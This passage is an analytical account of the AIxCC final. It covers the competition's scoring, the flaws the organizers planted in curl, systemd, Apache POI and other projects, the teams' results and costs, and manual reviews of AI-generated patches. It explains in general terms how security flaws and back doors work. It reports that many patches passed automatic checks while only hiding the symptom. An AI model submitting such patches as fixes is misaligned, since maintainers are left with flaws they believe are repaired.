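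The three practice rounds had two, 15 and 30 tasks, according to Kim and colleagues, and like the final, they ran without human help. They let the organizers test the scoring system as well as the competitors. The CGC teams also practiced before their final, but DARPA withheld the exact formula for performance penalties. AIxCC made its formulas public, and its *Open Source Archive* now includes the program that calculated the final scores.

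### One flaw from discovery to points

One delta scan involved a change to FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely. The change covered 373 lines in 10 files and introduced a buffer overflow. The project had seven harnesses, and the organizers sent a correct warning report about the flaw. The submission times below are invented, but the calculations follow the rules of the final.

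| Time after the task opened | Event | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h 30 min | The system submits an input that triggers the overflow | 2 × (0.5 + 4.5/12) | 1.75 |
| 2 h | The warning report arrives | | |
| 2 h 30 min | The system submits a patch that does not compile | | 0 |
| 3 h | The system submits a patch that adds the missing length check | 6 × (0.5 + 3/12) | 4.5 |
| 3 h | The system assesses the report as correct | 1 × (0.5 + 3/8) | 0.875 |
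| 3 h 15 min | The system bundles the proof, patch and report | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 | 6.125 |

The points add up to 13.25. Four of the five submissions were accurate, so r is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984. The final score for the task is 13.23 points, out of a possible 16 for a single flaw with a warning report.

Nearly half the points come from the bundle, although the system discovered nothing new in submitting it. The share was smaller in the actual results, where Team Atlanta earned 136 of its 393 points, or about 35 percent, from bundles.

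Now suppose the length check covers only one of two routes to the overflow. The patch stops the system's own proof, but another team's input takes the other route and still crashes the program, so the patch earns no points. The patch does not fix the flaw in the report, so the bundle is also wrong and subtracts half the value of the proof, or 0.875 points. That leaves 1.75 points. Two of the five submissions are accurate, so the multiplier falls to 0.8704 and the score to 1.52.

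### Testing patches against every team's proofs

A patch may pass one proof by rejecting only that input. For example, if a 200-letter name causes a crash, a system could block names of exactly 200 letters. The functional tests would pass, since few tests use such a name, but a 201-letter name would still overflow the buffer. Trail of Bits says the organizers used proofs from all the teams to encourage patches that fixed the cause of a flaw.

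This also solved a problem from the semifinal, where a system could patch only flaws that it had itself proved. In the final, a system could submit a patch without a proof, and the organizers tested the patch against proofs from other teams and from the people who wrote the task.

DARPA illustrates the method with a task in which four teams submit seven proofs and the task's authors supply three more. The ten proofs concern four flaws. Five of them trigger the first flaw, and a patch has to stop all five crashes to count as a repair. Only one proof triggers the last flaw, which the task's authors did not plant, so a patch for it could pass by blocking a single input. The method is therefore weakest for flaws that only one system discovers, including many real ones.

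Testing patches against other teams' proofs resembles the "consensus" score in the CGC qualifier, which a replacement program lost if any other team's attack succeeded against it. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a proof could also defeat a rival's patch and so lower the rival's accuracy. The systems could not study one another's patches, although *AIxCC curl details* describes competitors as trying to poke holes in them. Each system worked on its own copy of the task, and the organizers compared the results after the deadline.

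Even a large set of proofs cannot establish that a patch is good. Deleting all the code that releases memory, for example, stops every crash caused by releasing the same memory twice, but the program then uses more and more memory. DARPA gave this as an example of a patch it would reject. It also prohibited patches that hid a crash from the sanitizer, such as by moving the faulty code into a separate process. A program cannot reliably enforce rules like these, so people reviewed patches after the round.

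### What stayed artificial

The harnesses were the largest departure from ordinary security work. In the AIxCC final, the organizers had already chosen which functions to test, whereas Trail of Bits had needed an engineer to choose the functions in zlib and write harnesses for them.

The organizers also included five unscored tasks without harnesses. They came from the FreeRTOS kernel, the networking library lwIP, the encryption library OpenSSL and two Java projects, jt808 and sms4j. DARPA offered no extra budget for these tasks and promised not to send them at the same time as scored ones. OpenSSL also appeared as a scored full scan, with 30 harnesses and no planted flaws.

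DARPA does not explain why it left these tasks unscored, but grading them would have been difficult. A system that writes its own harness can easily cause a crash by misusing a library, such as by passing a 16-byte buffer and stating its length as 100. Someone would have to read the library's documentation to determine that the bug was in the harness, and doing this for thousands of proofs would require too much human judgment for an automatic competition. DARPA required proofs in the scored tasks to show a problem in the project itself, which was easier to check when everyone used the same harnesses.

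The final was also still limited to C and Java, and it left out the Linux kernel. Patches could change only code in the task's language, and every proof of a vulnerability had to run on one processor type and one fuzzing engine. A flaw that let someone log in without a password might not cause a crash, so it would go unscored unless a sanitizer or harness detected its effects.

The time limits were artificial too. A patch submitted just before the six-hour deadline scored half as much as an immediate one, although few maintainers would mind waiting six hours. DARPA considered measuring how much patches slowed the software, but only for honorary awards.

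### Scale and results

The scored round lasted 142.7 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. If a team went over either limit, its later submissions did not count.

Published counts of the tasks differ. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks from 24 projects, plus the five without harnesses. Together these match the 53 tasks and 28 projects in Carney's award presentation, if OpenSSL, which appears in both groups, is counted once. Trail of Bits (2025) gives 48 tasks from 23 projects, Kim and colleagues list 55 tasks including the unscored ones, and lkmidas recalls 60. The count by Zhang and colleagues is the most reliable because they worked from the organizers' database and list each scored task.

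Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43.

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54/63 | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 43/63 | 68% |
| Found flaws that a system also patched | 43/54 | 80% |

DARPA's news release says teams "patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 68 percent is a share of all planted flaws, including those nobody found. The release also refers to the final's "63 challenges", although 63 is the number of flaws. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total. Carney's slides use the original total, so they still show the lower rates of 77 and 61 percent.

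In the semifinal, the systems found 37 percent of the vulnerabilities and patched 25 percent. The average time to produce a patch also fell, from two hours to 45 minutes in the final. The systems had improved, but they also had more time and far larger budgets, and they no longer had to work on the Linux kernel. It is not possible to tell from these rates how much each change contributed.

As in the semifinal, the combined totals are higher than any one system's. Kim and colleagues credit Team Atlanta with 43 flaws, or 68 percent of the corrected total.

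| Team | Points | Flaws found | Spending | Spending per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | $103,300 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | $39,600 | $181 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | $31,800 | $151 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | $75,400 | $490 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | $57,800 | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | $39,800 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | $7,800 | about $810 |

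Money was not the main limit for most teams. Team Atlanta spent 87 percent of its cloud budget and 59 percent of its language-model budget, but five of the seven teams spent less than a quarter of their language-model budgets. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner while spending about $1,100 on language models, though it also spent $38,700 on computing.

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per "competition task", which Carney's slides define as the cost of one successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle. A system that proved, patched and bundled a single flaw would have had three successes. However, DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, which companies pay people for reporting flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

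The $152 figure probably also counts repeated proofs of the same flaw. Carney puts total spending at $359,000, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Even if all seven systems had proved each of the 54 flaws and patched each of the 43, the total would be only 679 successful proofs and patches. Assessments, bundles and real flaws would add a few hundred at most. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

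A bounty normally pays for one distinct flaw, so spending per flaw found is a fairer comparison. Among the six teams that found more than one flaw, this spending ranged from about $935 for Theori to $2,700 for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. It also covered patches and assessments. These amounts are still low compared with large bounties, but they exclude the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist had received $2 million in prize money after the semifinal.

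## Planted flaws in real code: the curl tasks

The projects in the AIxCC final were real, but the organizers had written most of the 63 planted flaws themselves. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, examined the organizers' changes to curl, and his description of them in *AIxCC curl details* (October 2025) shows how this affected the test.

AIxCC's *cURL* explains that operating systems, cloud services and connected devices depend on curl, and that it handles untrusted data. The organizers had already used curl in the practice rounds, so in the final they used it only for delta scans.

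| Planted flaws | Lines changed | Teams that proved a flaw | Teams that patched a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer, "medium" | 881 | 1 | 2 |
| Null pointer, "hard" | 940 | 0 | 1 |
| Null pointer, "maniac"; header overflow | 1,252 | 3 | 3 |
| Format string; leap second | 657 | 5 | 4 |
| None | 51,469 | 0 | 0 |

### The six flaws

For each of the three null-pointer flaws, the organizers added support for a made-up network protocol, such as "totallyfineprotocl" or "alliswellprotocoll". If a server sends the right replies, curl tries to use a pointer that holds address zero, and crashes. Stenberg found the code rather crude and the three versions nearly identical.

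In the medium version, the server has to send four fixed replies, according to AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2*. In an earlier version, probably from a practice round, it had to send only one.

In the hard version, the server sends a block of bytes, which curl transforms in several steps, and the server then has to send back the result of each step. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3* describes two of these steps. One flips four of the eight bits in every byte, and the next adds 126 and shifts the bits two places to the left. If each step works on the previous result, a block starting with the letter A (byte 65) would start with 57 after the first of these steps and 220 after the second. The maniac version has only one transformation, encryption. The server has to encrypt its text with a key written in the code and send the result in base64, a way of writing bytes as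 ordinary characters.

The header overflow closely resembles the one in the 16-byte name buffer described earlier. Web servers can send a header called X-Powered-By, which names the software that produced a page. The organizers made curl copy its value into a 64-byte buffer, using the value's length instead of the buffer's size. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned* classifies this as a stack overflow, while Stenberg calls it a heap overflow. Stenberg is probably right, since the buffer belongs to a structure that holds the state of a request, not to one function's temporary storage.

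The organizers also suggest two one-line repairs for the overflow, and neither works as written. One always copies 64 bytes, so it reads past the end of any shorter value. The other copies as many bytes as the destination already contains, which is none if the buffer starts empty. These errors show that even someone who plants a flaw can get its repair wrong, though the patch the organizers used for scoring may differ from these lines.

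The format-string flaw is in curl's code for DICT, an old protocol for looking up words in online dictionaries. DICT has an optional login that curl never supported. The organizers added it, along with a leftover debugging message that sends the username to the server. Curl's sending function treats codes such as "%s" as instructions to insert a value from memory, so a username containing these codes can make curl read memory it should not. Passing the username as data fixes the flaw, because curl then treats the codes as ordinary text.

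The leap-second flaw required the most specialized knowledge. The organizers made curl look up the seconds of a file's modification time in a list with entries for 0 to 59. Clocks occasionally add a leap second, numbered 60, and if the modification time falls on one, curl reads past the end of the list. AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds* explains that this can happen only because the organizers also added a line switching curl to a time zone setting that counts leap seconds. To trigger the flaw, a system had to simulate a complete file-transfer session, set an option that the organizers had added to the harness for this flaw, and choose a date that fell on a leap second.

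The task without a planted flaw puzzled Stenberg, who wondered whether the competition's website had a mistake or the task was a trick question. It contained the ordinary changes between curl 8.13.0 and 8.14.0, according to AIxCC's *Towering Attitude*. No team scored on it. As with the zlib audit, this result alone doesn't show whether the systems missed a flaw or there was no flaw the harnesses could reach.

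### Easy to see but hard to trigger

Stenberg thought the flaws were straightforward and suspected many current tools could find them. He wanted future competitions to use harder ones, though he acknowledged this would mean more work for the organizers. He added that he had not looked much at the other projects, whose flaws might have been harder.

His verdict is about reading the code, but some of the curl flaws were difficult to trigger. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's planted flaws, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours per run. In three runs, it missed at least four of the six curl flaws, including the header overflow, which the organizers had described as easy to trigger. The fuzzer and all seven competing systems missed the hard and maniac null pointers. Zhang and colleagues blame the systems' failures on language models' repeated mistakes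 in calculating the transformed bytes, and think systems need to check such calculations with other tools.

One team nevertheless patched the hard version, although no team had triggered it. This supports Stenberg's view that the mistake was easy to see.

Much of the difficulty in triggering the flaw came from the harness. A real malicious server could read curl's messages and calculate each reply in turn, which the organizers call "utterly trivial". In the competition, a system had to put all the server's replies into a single input before curl started running. The task therefore measured whether a system could predict a program's behavior, a useful skill but one an attacker would not have needed.

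Stenberg suspected that the teams' real obstacle was the number of other possible problems their tools reported. ZeroPath, which makes a code-analysis tool, had recently reported more than 600 potential issues to curl. This was probably less of an obstacle in the curl tasks than he supposed, because the delta scans showed the systems which lines had changed. Of the 22 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer missed and the competing systems found, 15 were in delta scans.

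The organizers say that puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into specially prepared programs, inspired the null-pointer series. The CGC had similar inventions. Schmidt's *Final Event Style Sample Challenge* describes a sample program that uses a "Cyborg Text Transfer Protocol" supposedly designed by robots for robots. In effect, the AI Cyber Challenge's organizers put a small challenge binary inside curl. The systems still had to build a program of about 240,000 lines and work out which of its 17 harnesses reached the new code, but the flaw itself was no more realistic than one in DECREE.

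Real flaws in curl are much harder to find than planted ones. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that Mythos, an Anthropic language model, found a single low-severity problem in its first scan of the project. He attributes this to years of relentless work on the code. The flaws the organizers planted had been through none of that review, so finding them is weak evidence that a system could find the flaws that remain in curl.

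### Old flaws or new ones

Accounts differ on where the planted flaws came from. In July 2025, while the scored round was under way, Trail of Bits wrote that they were often historic vulnerabilities the organizers had reintroduced. Stenberg was also told that reintroducing old vulnerabilities had been the general idea, and he did not know why the organizers had not done so for curl. Zhang and colleagues write that most of the flaws were new ones inspired by old ones.

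The organizers' notes on individual tasks support Zhang and colleagues. In them, the organizers state whether each flaw is a "replay" of an earlier one. The table covers 28 flaws from 12 tasks. These tasks are not a random sample, but they include nearly half of the planted flaws.

| Origin | Flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerability, restored | 2 | Log4j, dav1d |
| Old OSS-Fuzz finding, rebuilt | 2 | systemd |
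| New flaw that turned out to match an old one | 1 | Apache POI |
| Real flaw that the organizers discovered | 1 | Apache POI |
| New flaw or back door | 22 | All six in curl |

Trail of Bits' description fits DARPA's first sample task, the restored kernel overflow, better than it fits the final. The company was a competitor, so it could not have seen the final's flaws when it wrote the description.

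The organizers avoided old flaws mainly because language models might remember the published answers, a problem that also affects benchmarks built from historical flaws. A reader suggested this explanation to Stenberg, who found it reasonable but thought the organizers could have altered an old curl flaw enough to keep models from remembering the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar policy for most of the final, but the organizers did not follow it for curl. Their notes do not trace any of the six flaws to an earlier curl vulnerability.

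Planting flaws gave the organizers control over difficulty as well as known answers. They could write four versions of one mistake, each harder to reach than the last, and see at which point the systems stopped finding it. They could not have found such a series in curl's history.

The two restored vulnerabilities show that a famous flaw does not guarantee a high score. AIxCC's *Brick Pony* used Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in Log4j that let attackers run code by getting a program to log particular text. The organizers expected systems to recognize it easily, and Jazzer has a sanitizer for this kind of flaw, but only three of the seven teams proved it. Some of the other systems had stopped working by then.

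For the other, AIxCC's *CVE-2024-1580*, the organizers used the version of the video decoder dav1d from just before its developers fixed an integer overflow. Google's Project Zero had reported the flaw and published an article about it. Only Trail of Bits' system found it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the flaw showed up with UBSAN, the sanitizer for undefined operations, but not with the more common ASAN. A model might have been trained on the article, but its system still had to run UBSAN to detect the flaw.

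An input that triggers a newly planted flaw may already be public. AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* is a set of flaws in Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. One author created a flaw by removing two safety checks, and later discovered that a file in POI's test collection already triggered it.

The same task shows another way to avoid memorized answers. Its author found a real, unreported flaw in a POI tool that unpacks files. The tool trusted the file names inside a document, so an attacker could make it write outside the intended folder. The organizers note that no language model could have memorized a report of this flaw. But such tasks are hard to produce in large numbers because the organizers have to find each flaw themselves.

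### Flaws planted to test repairs

The organizers deliberately made some planted flaws easy to find. In AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, they put four such flaws into systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux computers. They expected every competing system to trigger all four, and wanted to see whether the systems could tell the flaws apart and repair their causes.

One of the four involved a new kind of prefix for systemd's device rules. The code tracked the start of a rule's text in two ways, which gave different positions when a prefix appeared twice. A system could stop the crash by adding a length check, but the organizers thought a maintainer would accept only a patch that removed the incorrect pointer. Two others were double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice. Several harnesses could trigger each double free, so a single flaw could appear to be several.

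Only five of the seven teams proved any of the systemd flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that one of them, a double free, occurs only when the harness runs the same input a second time. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that tested an input only once discarded valid proofs.

AIxCC's *rabbit fix* tested whether systems would repair every copy of a mistake. The organizers planted five one-byte over-reads in a single function of shadowsocks-libev, a program that encrypts and relays internet traffic. The five differed only in their line numbers, and many systems wrongly grouped them as one flaw when sorting their crashes. This error did less harm to the repairs. Three systems recognized the pattern and fixed all the copies together, including some they had never triggered.

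Other tasks had flaws that were meant to be hard to trigger but simple to repair. In FreeRDP, the remote-control program from the scoring example, the code measured a name in a security certificate up to its first zero byte, reserved that much memory, and then copied the longer length given in the certificate. In the organizers' sample crash, it reserved 5 bytes and wrote 20. AIxCC's *reflect hospitalities* explains that an input had to follow the certificate format closely to reach this code, which would hinder a fuzzer, but a language model could learn the format from the code. Four teams proved the flaw and two patched it.

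One Wireshark flaw, in AIxCC's *brown eyebrow*, was supposed to be easy to identify but hard to trigger, and only one team proved it. Another, in *cold double*, used a function that returns a network packet's stated length instead of the length that actually arrived. Wireshark's documentation warns developers about this function, but the code looks safe to anyone who hasn't read the warning. The organizers planted the flaw deliberately, but it is a realistic mistake.

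These designs let the organizers test one skill at a time, which they could hardly have done with real flaws. But the systemd task also required judging whether a maintainer would accept the repair, which could not be scored automatically.

### Back doors and flags

Some of the planted flaws were back doors, code whose only purpose is to do harm when it receives a particular input. In capture-the-flag contests, players prove they have broken into a program by retrieving a secret text called a flag. Zhang and colleagues found that three of the final's flaws contained a "flag" string and that a system could repair them by deleting the marked code. The three flaws were curl's medium null pointer, one of the systemd flaws, and a flaw in Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files.

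Attackers hide back doors in open-source projects, as one did in the compression software XZ Utils in 2024, but they have no reason to label them. DARPA banned recognizing the organizers' coding style, but a language model that reads the code may notice such a label even if its developers never told it to look. The final's XZ task was unrelated to the 2024 attack. AIxCC's *decoration contrast* describes a flaw in an invented checksum for an invented file type.

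Two of the POI flaws were back doors that shut the program down when a spreadsheet had a particular sheet name. The organizers considered them entry-level repairs, since a system only had to remove the added code. But no team scored a patch for any of the five flaws in that task. Zhang and colleagues point out that one of the two crashes stopped the whole Java environment and left little information about where it had started. The repair may have looked easier to the organizers than it was because they knew where they had put the code.

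### Research on planted flaws

Researchers were planting flaws in real programs long before AIxCC. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) automated the process in *LAVA*. Their tool runs a program to find input bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, then adds code that pushes a pointer out of bounds when those bytes equal a chosen number. It can plant thousands of flaws, each with an input that triggers it.

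They tested the method by planting 2,265 flaws in four small Unix programs, 2,136 of them in one. A fuzzer and a tool based on symbolic execution together found 41, or less than 2 percent. Three years later, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) found nearly all of them with *REDQUEEN*, a fuzzer that records which values a program compares with its input and copies them into the next attempt. This technique also helps with real programs, but the planted flaws depended on such comparisons far more than real flaws do, so a tool could score well on them just by getting past these artificial checks.

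Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built their benchmark, *Magma*, from real flaws. They took newer versions of seven open-source projects and reversed the fixes for known vulnerabilities, which restored 118 flaws. They also added checks that record whether an input reaches a flaw and whether it meets the conditions for triggering it, so researchers do not have to infer this from crashes. They tested seven fuzzers for more than 200,000 processor-hours in total. Restored flaws were a drawback for AIxCC because the answers were public, but this mattered less for *Magma* because fuzzers do not use vulnerability reports.

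The most direct comparison of planted and real flaws is *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021). Two of its authors had also worked on LAVA. The team used more than 80 years of processor time to run eight fuzzers on 20 programs, which together contained planted flaws and 50 real flaws with CVE numbers. The fuzzers found many of the planted flaws and none of the real ones. Bundt and colleagues think this may be because the planted flaws were much closer to the parts of the program that fuzzers reach easily. Flaws planted by newer tools were harder to find than those planted by older tools, but still significantly easier to find than the real ones.

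This result does not apply directly to AIxCC. In that study, software planted the flaws and the fuzzers had no help from language models, while people wrote most of the planted flaws in the final. The curl series also shows that an author can place a flaw where a fuzzer would not normally reach it. But the study is a good reason not to use the share of planted flaws that AIxCC systems found, 86 percent, as an estimate of the share of real flaws they would find. The final's rate depends on the mix of flaws the organizers chose, and an ordinary fuzzer could find about half of them.

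The same caution applies to the CGC, where the organizers had commissioned both the programs and their flaws. Competitors also exploited some flaws the programmers had introduced by accident, but nobody knows how many of these the programs contained, so those successes don't give a detection rate either.

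## What the AIxCC final's scores measured

A finalist's score depended both on how well its system could find and repair flaws and on whether the system was still running when a task arrived. To separate these two factors, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on the same 63 planted flaws in a laboratory and compared the results with those of the competing systems.

Many of the paper's authors had a stake in the competition. They include members of Team Atlanta, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the final. A gift from Team Atlanta helped pay for the work. The authors' affiliations matter less for the scores, which come from the competition's database, than for the explanations of why particular systems failed.

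### What simpler tools could do

The discovery test used the ordinary fuzzer that had missed most of the curl flaws. Many copies ran at once and shared promising inputs. A flaw counted as found if at least one of three runs, each up to six hours long, detected it.

The repair test used two language-model agents, programs in which a model searches the code, edits it and reacts to the results. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, one of several patching agents in Team Atlanta's system. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), which repeated the test with newer models, reports that an agent received the source code, an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report. The agent had three attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

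The competing systems also had to handle up to eight tasks at once, manage their own machines and decide what to submit, none of which the simpler tools had to do.

| Planted flaws | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| The fuzzer found | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Only the competing systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The fuzzer found 34 flaws in total, as many as Theori and more than four other finalists, three of which found 28 each. The comparison slightly favors the fuzzer, since each competing system had only one run. But all seven systems included a fuzzer, so most of them found fewer flaws in the final than their most basic component could have found under good conditions.

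Together, the systems did much better than the fuzzer on Java. Many of the flaws the fuzzer missed required input in a strict format, or input that the program decoded before using. In one task based on PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, the dangerous data had to arrive inside a compressed block. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random will usually corrupt the block, while a language model can read the code, write the required data and compress it correctly.

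Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of the 22 extra discoveries. Their best evidence is the system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed. But they did not test each system with its language model switched off. Some teams also brought private collections of test inputs, which might have helped an ordinary fuzzer too.

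In the repair test, MultiRetrieval correctly patched 31 flaws and Claude Code 33. Together they patched 36 different flaws, most of them textbook cases such as a missing length check close to the crash. The competing systems patched 43, including 16 that neither agent could repair, but failed to patch nine that at least one agent had repaired. The agents had an advantage, however, because they were given an input that triggered each flaw.

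### Why systems missed flaws that simple tools caught

Most of the causes had little to do with security analysis. PDFBox's build downloads its own copy of Jazzer, so it bypassed the modified versions that teams had installed. One task based on the image library libavif started its fuzzer in a nonstandard way, which also broke some systems' setup.

Wireshark was too big for some systems. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up 20.9 GB, and the files a system compiled for one Wireshark task could fill about a terabyte of disk. A system that did not delete files it no longer needed could run out of space and crash.

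Other failures came from how systems checked their inputs. For example, the systemd double free needs repeated runs to detect, and the dav1d overflow needs UBSAN.

One PDFBox harness also caused trouble for the fuzzer. It led to six planted flaws, four that made the program run for too long and two that used up its memory. A timeout gives little information about its cause, so the systems struggled to tell these flaws apart. The flaw that was easiest to trigger also kept interrupting the search before it could reach others. A system could have patched that flaw and continued searching the repaired program, but none tried.

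Time pressure during the final also affected repair. The MultiRetrieval agent could fix one of the Wireshark flaws in the laboratory. It failed to fix that flaw in the final because Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, so that it could keep up with dozens of others, and building Wireshark used most of that time.

### How uptime and accuracy decided the ranking

| Team | Points from proofs | Points from patches | Correct patches, of those counted | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
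|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 31 of 37 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 19 of 24 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 20 of 63 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 14 of 60 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 11 of 11 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

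The teams in second to fifth place had similar proof scores, within seven points of one another. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more from proofs than any of them but finished sixth, because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to stability. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up at first, but Trail of Bits gained little after the third phase and Theori little after the fourth. A Wireshark task in the third phase probably triggered these slowdowns. Theori's system also seems to have had trouble closing finished tasks, since during the third phase it was still reporting language-model activity on tasks from the first. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory early on and never recovered.

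These failures lost teams many points because a system had to be running to score, and several tasks with easy flaws, including the systemd and shadowsocks-libev tasks, came out in the third phase or later.

Team Atlanta's system had failures too. It scored nothing on the Apache POI tasks, though it kept reporting that it was active. The team also discovered a serious flaw hours before the deadline. To avoid patching test harnesses by mistake, the system skipped any file with "fuzz" in its path, but the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names of an integration test, which would have made the system skip every file. The final's projects turned out not to have such names.

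The team had built three flaw-finding systems, one for C, one for Java and one for any language. The systems shared as little as possible so that if one broke down, the others could continue.

Accuracy decided second place. Theori submitted many patches for flaws it had not proved. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits inferred from an interview that Theori allowed itself up to two such patches for each patch backed by a proof. Three of the unproved patches were correct, according to Team Atlanta, which had disabled such patches in its own system. Two-thirds of Theori's counted patches were wrong, mostly because it submitted bursts of bad patches on a few tasks.

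The scoring formula was lenient, so these errors reduced Theori's score by only 7.2 percent. Without any penalties, however, Theori would have led Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220, a change in ranking worth $1.5 million in prize money.

### Noise or a realistic demand

Much of this is noise for anyone trying to learn which techniques work best. The organizers assigned tasks to phases in no particular order, so if the troublesome Wireshark task had come last, Trail of Bits and Theori might have scored for much longer. The submission bug at 42-b3yond-6ug is not evidence of how well its methods repaired code. A second scored round would have shown how much was luck, but it would have been expensive.

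Teams also chose their techniques for stability. lkmidas recalls that many researchers at 42-b3yond-6ug wanted to try new ideas, but their mentor persuaded them to use methods they knew would work. lkmidas thought this was logical for the format, though he suspected that DARPA really wanted systems built around language models, like Theori's.

The opposite view is that the final tested abilities that tools need in practice. Real projects are awkward to build, and a tool that cannot build a project will find nothing in it. Georgia Tech (2026), announcing the presentation of the analysis at a security conference, treated reliability as equal in importance to intelligence. Huang, Sheng and colleagues, in *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*, called building a reliable system "very hard". Several strategies in their system saved candidate inputs under the same file name, so a failed input could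 overwrite a successful one before the system submitted it. The team discovered this only in the second practice round.

This view is right about builds, disk space and sanitizers, which would trouble any user, but it is less convincing about crashes that ended a team's round. A company whose scanner ran out of memory would restart it within hours, but the rules prohibited Lacrosse from doing so. The ban on human help made the final a fair test of autonomy, but it also made a single fault far more damaging than it would normally be.

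A later experiment, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence about technique alone. It tested the top three teams' patching components with newer language models on 213 repair tasks, each with an input that triggered the flaw. Team Atlanta's component solved 48.4 percent, Trail of Bits' 42.7 percent and Theori's 29.6 percent, the same order as in the final. So the ranking was probably not just luck, at least for repair. But Team Atlanta's component had four times the budget, and brittle engineering still affected the results. Theori's component stopped whenever a patch failed to apply and it had no other patch on record, and Trail of Bits' often could not find the relevant code.

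The records from the final do not conclusively explain the crashes. The organizers designed their data collection for live monitoring and scoring, and teams chose what to upload, so Zhang and colleagues present their explanations as likely hypotheses. They recommend that future organizers record the systems' intermediate results, their decisions and the state of the machines they run on.

They also suggest that organizers enter their own simple systems as baselines. A baseline run under the same conditions would help show whether a task was hard or the competing systems had just broken down. The CGC had no official baseline either, but fuzyll later used its score records to work out how an idle system would have ranked.

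### Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

The laboratory test also showed that an automatic check can establish little about a patch to real code. A patch passed if the project still compiled, its tests succeeded and the original input no longer caused a crash. Zhang and colleagues then reviewed the passing patches by hand.

| Agent | Patches that passed automatic checks | Wrong on manual review | Share wrong |
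|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 37.7% |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 45.6% |

One of the wrong patches, for libavif, stopped the crash but produced images with the wrong colors at their edges, an error the tests did not check for. The library converts between two ways of storing color, and the result for one pixel depends on its neighbors. The patch handled those neighbors incorrectly.

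Another patch was for Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which point to other files, often by a path relative to the link's own location. An attacker could use a link to reach files outside the folder where the archive was being unpacked. A correct patch checks where the link leads without changing it. The agent's patch rewrote relative links as absolute ones, so they would break if a user later moved the folder. Without the organizers' manual review after the round, patches like these two would have earned full points in the final.

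Georgia Tech's announcement applies the range of 38 to 46 percent to AI-generated patches in general, but the figures are for these two agents only. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits did better in the final, where 84 and 79 percent of their counted patches were correct. Shellphish submitted only 11 patches, but none were wrong, perhaps because its system fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch.

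Better models have reduced the problem but not removed it. When Team Atlanta repeated the test in early 2026 with ten combinations of agents and models, the best repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, compared with Claude Code's 33 in the original test. About 20 percent of the best combinations' passing patches were still wrong. The team read all 630 patches by hand and found 145 that passed the checks but were wrong. The most common fault, found in 55 of them, was changing the program's normal behavior. Another 38 hid the symptom without fixing the cause. The reviewers could not agree on four patches.

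The CGC's test generators were a stronger check than a real project's tests on whether a repaired program still worked. CGC authors could write them because they had invented the programs and knew exactly what each should do. An equivalent for libavif would have to decode thousands of images and check the color of every pixel. A real project's tests cover what its developers thought worth testing, which may not include the code a patch changes. However, the CGC's tests also passed generic patches that left flaws in place.

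Shen and colleagues built a partial substitute for these generators. For each task, they prepared a correct patch by hand, then used fuzzers to produce two sets of inputs, one that crashed the flawed program and one that was harmless. A candidate patch had to stop all the crashes, pass the project's tests and give the same output as the correct patch on the harmless inputs.

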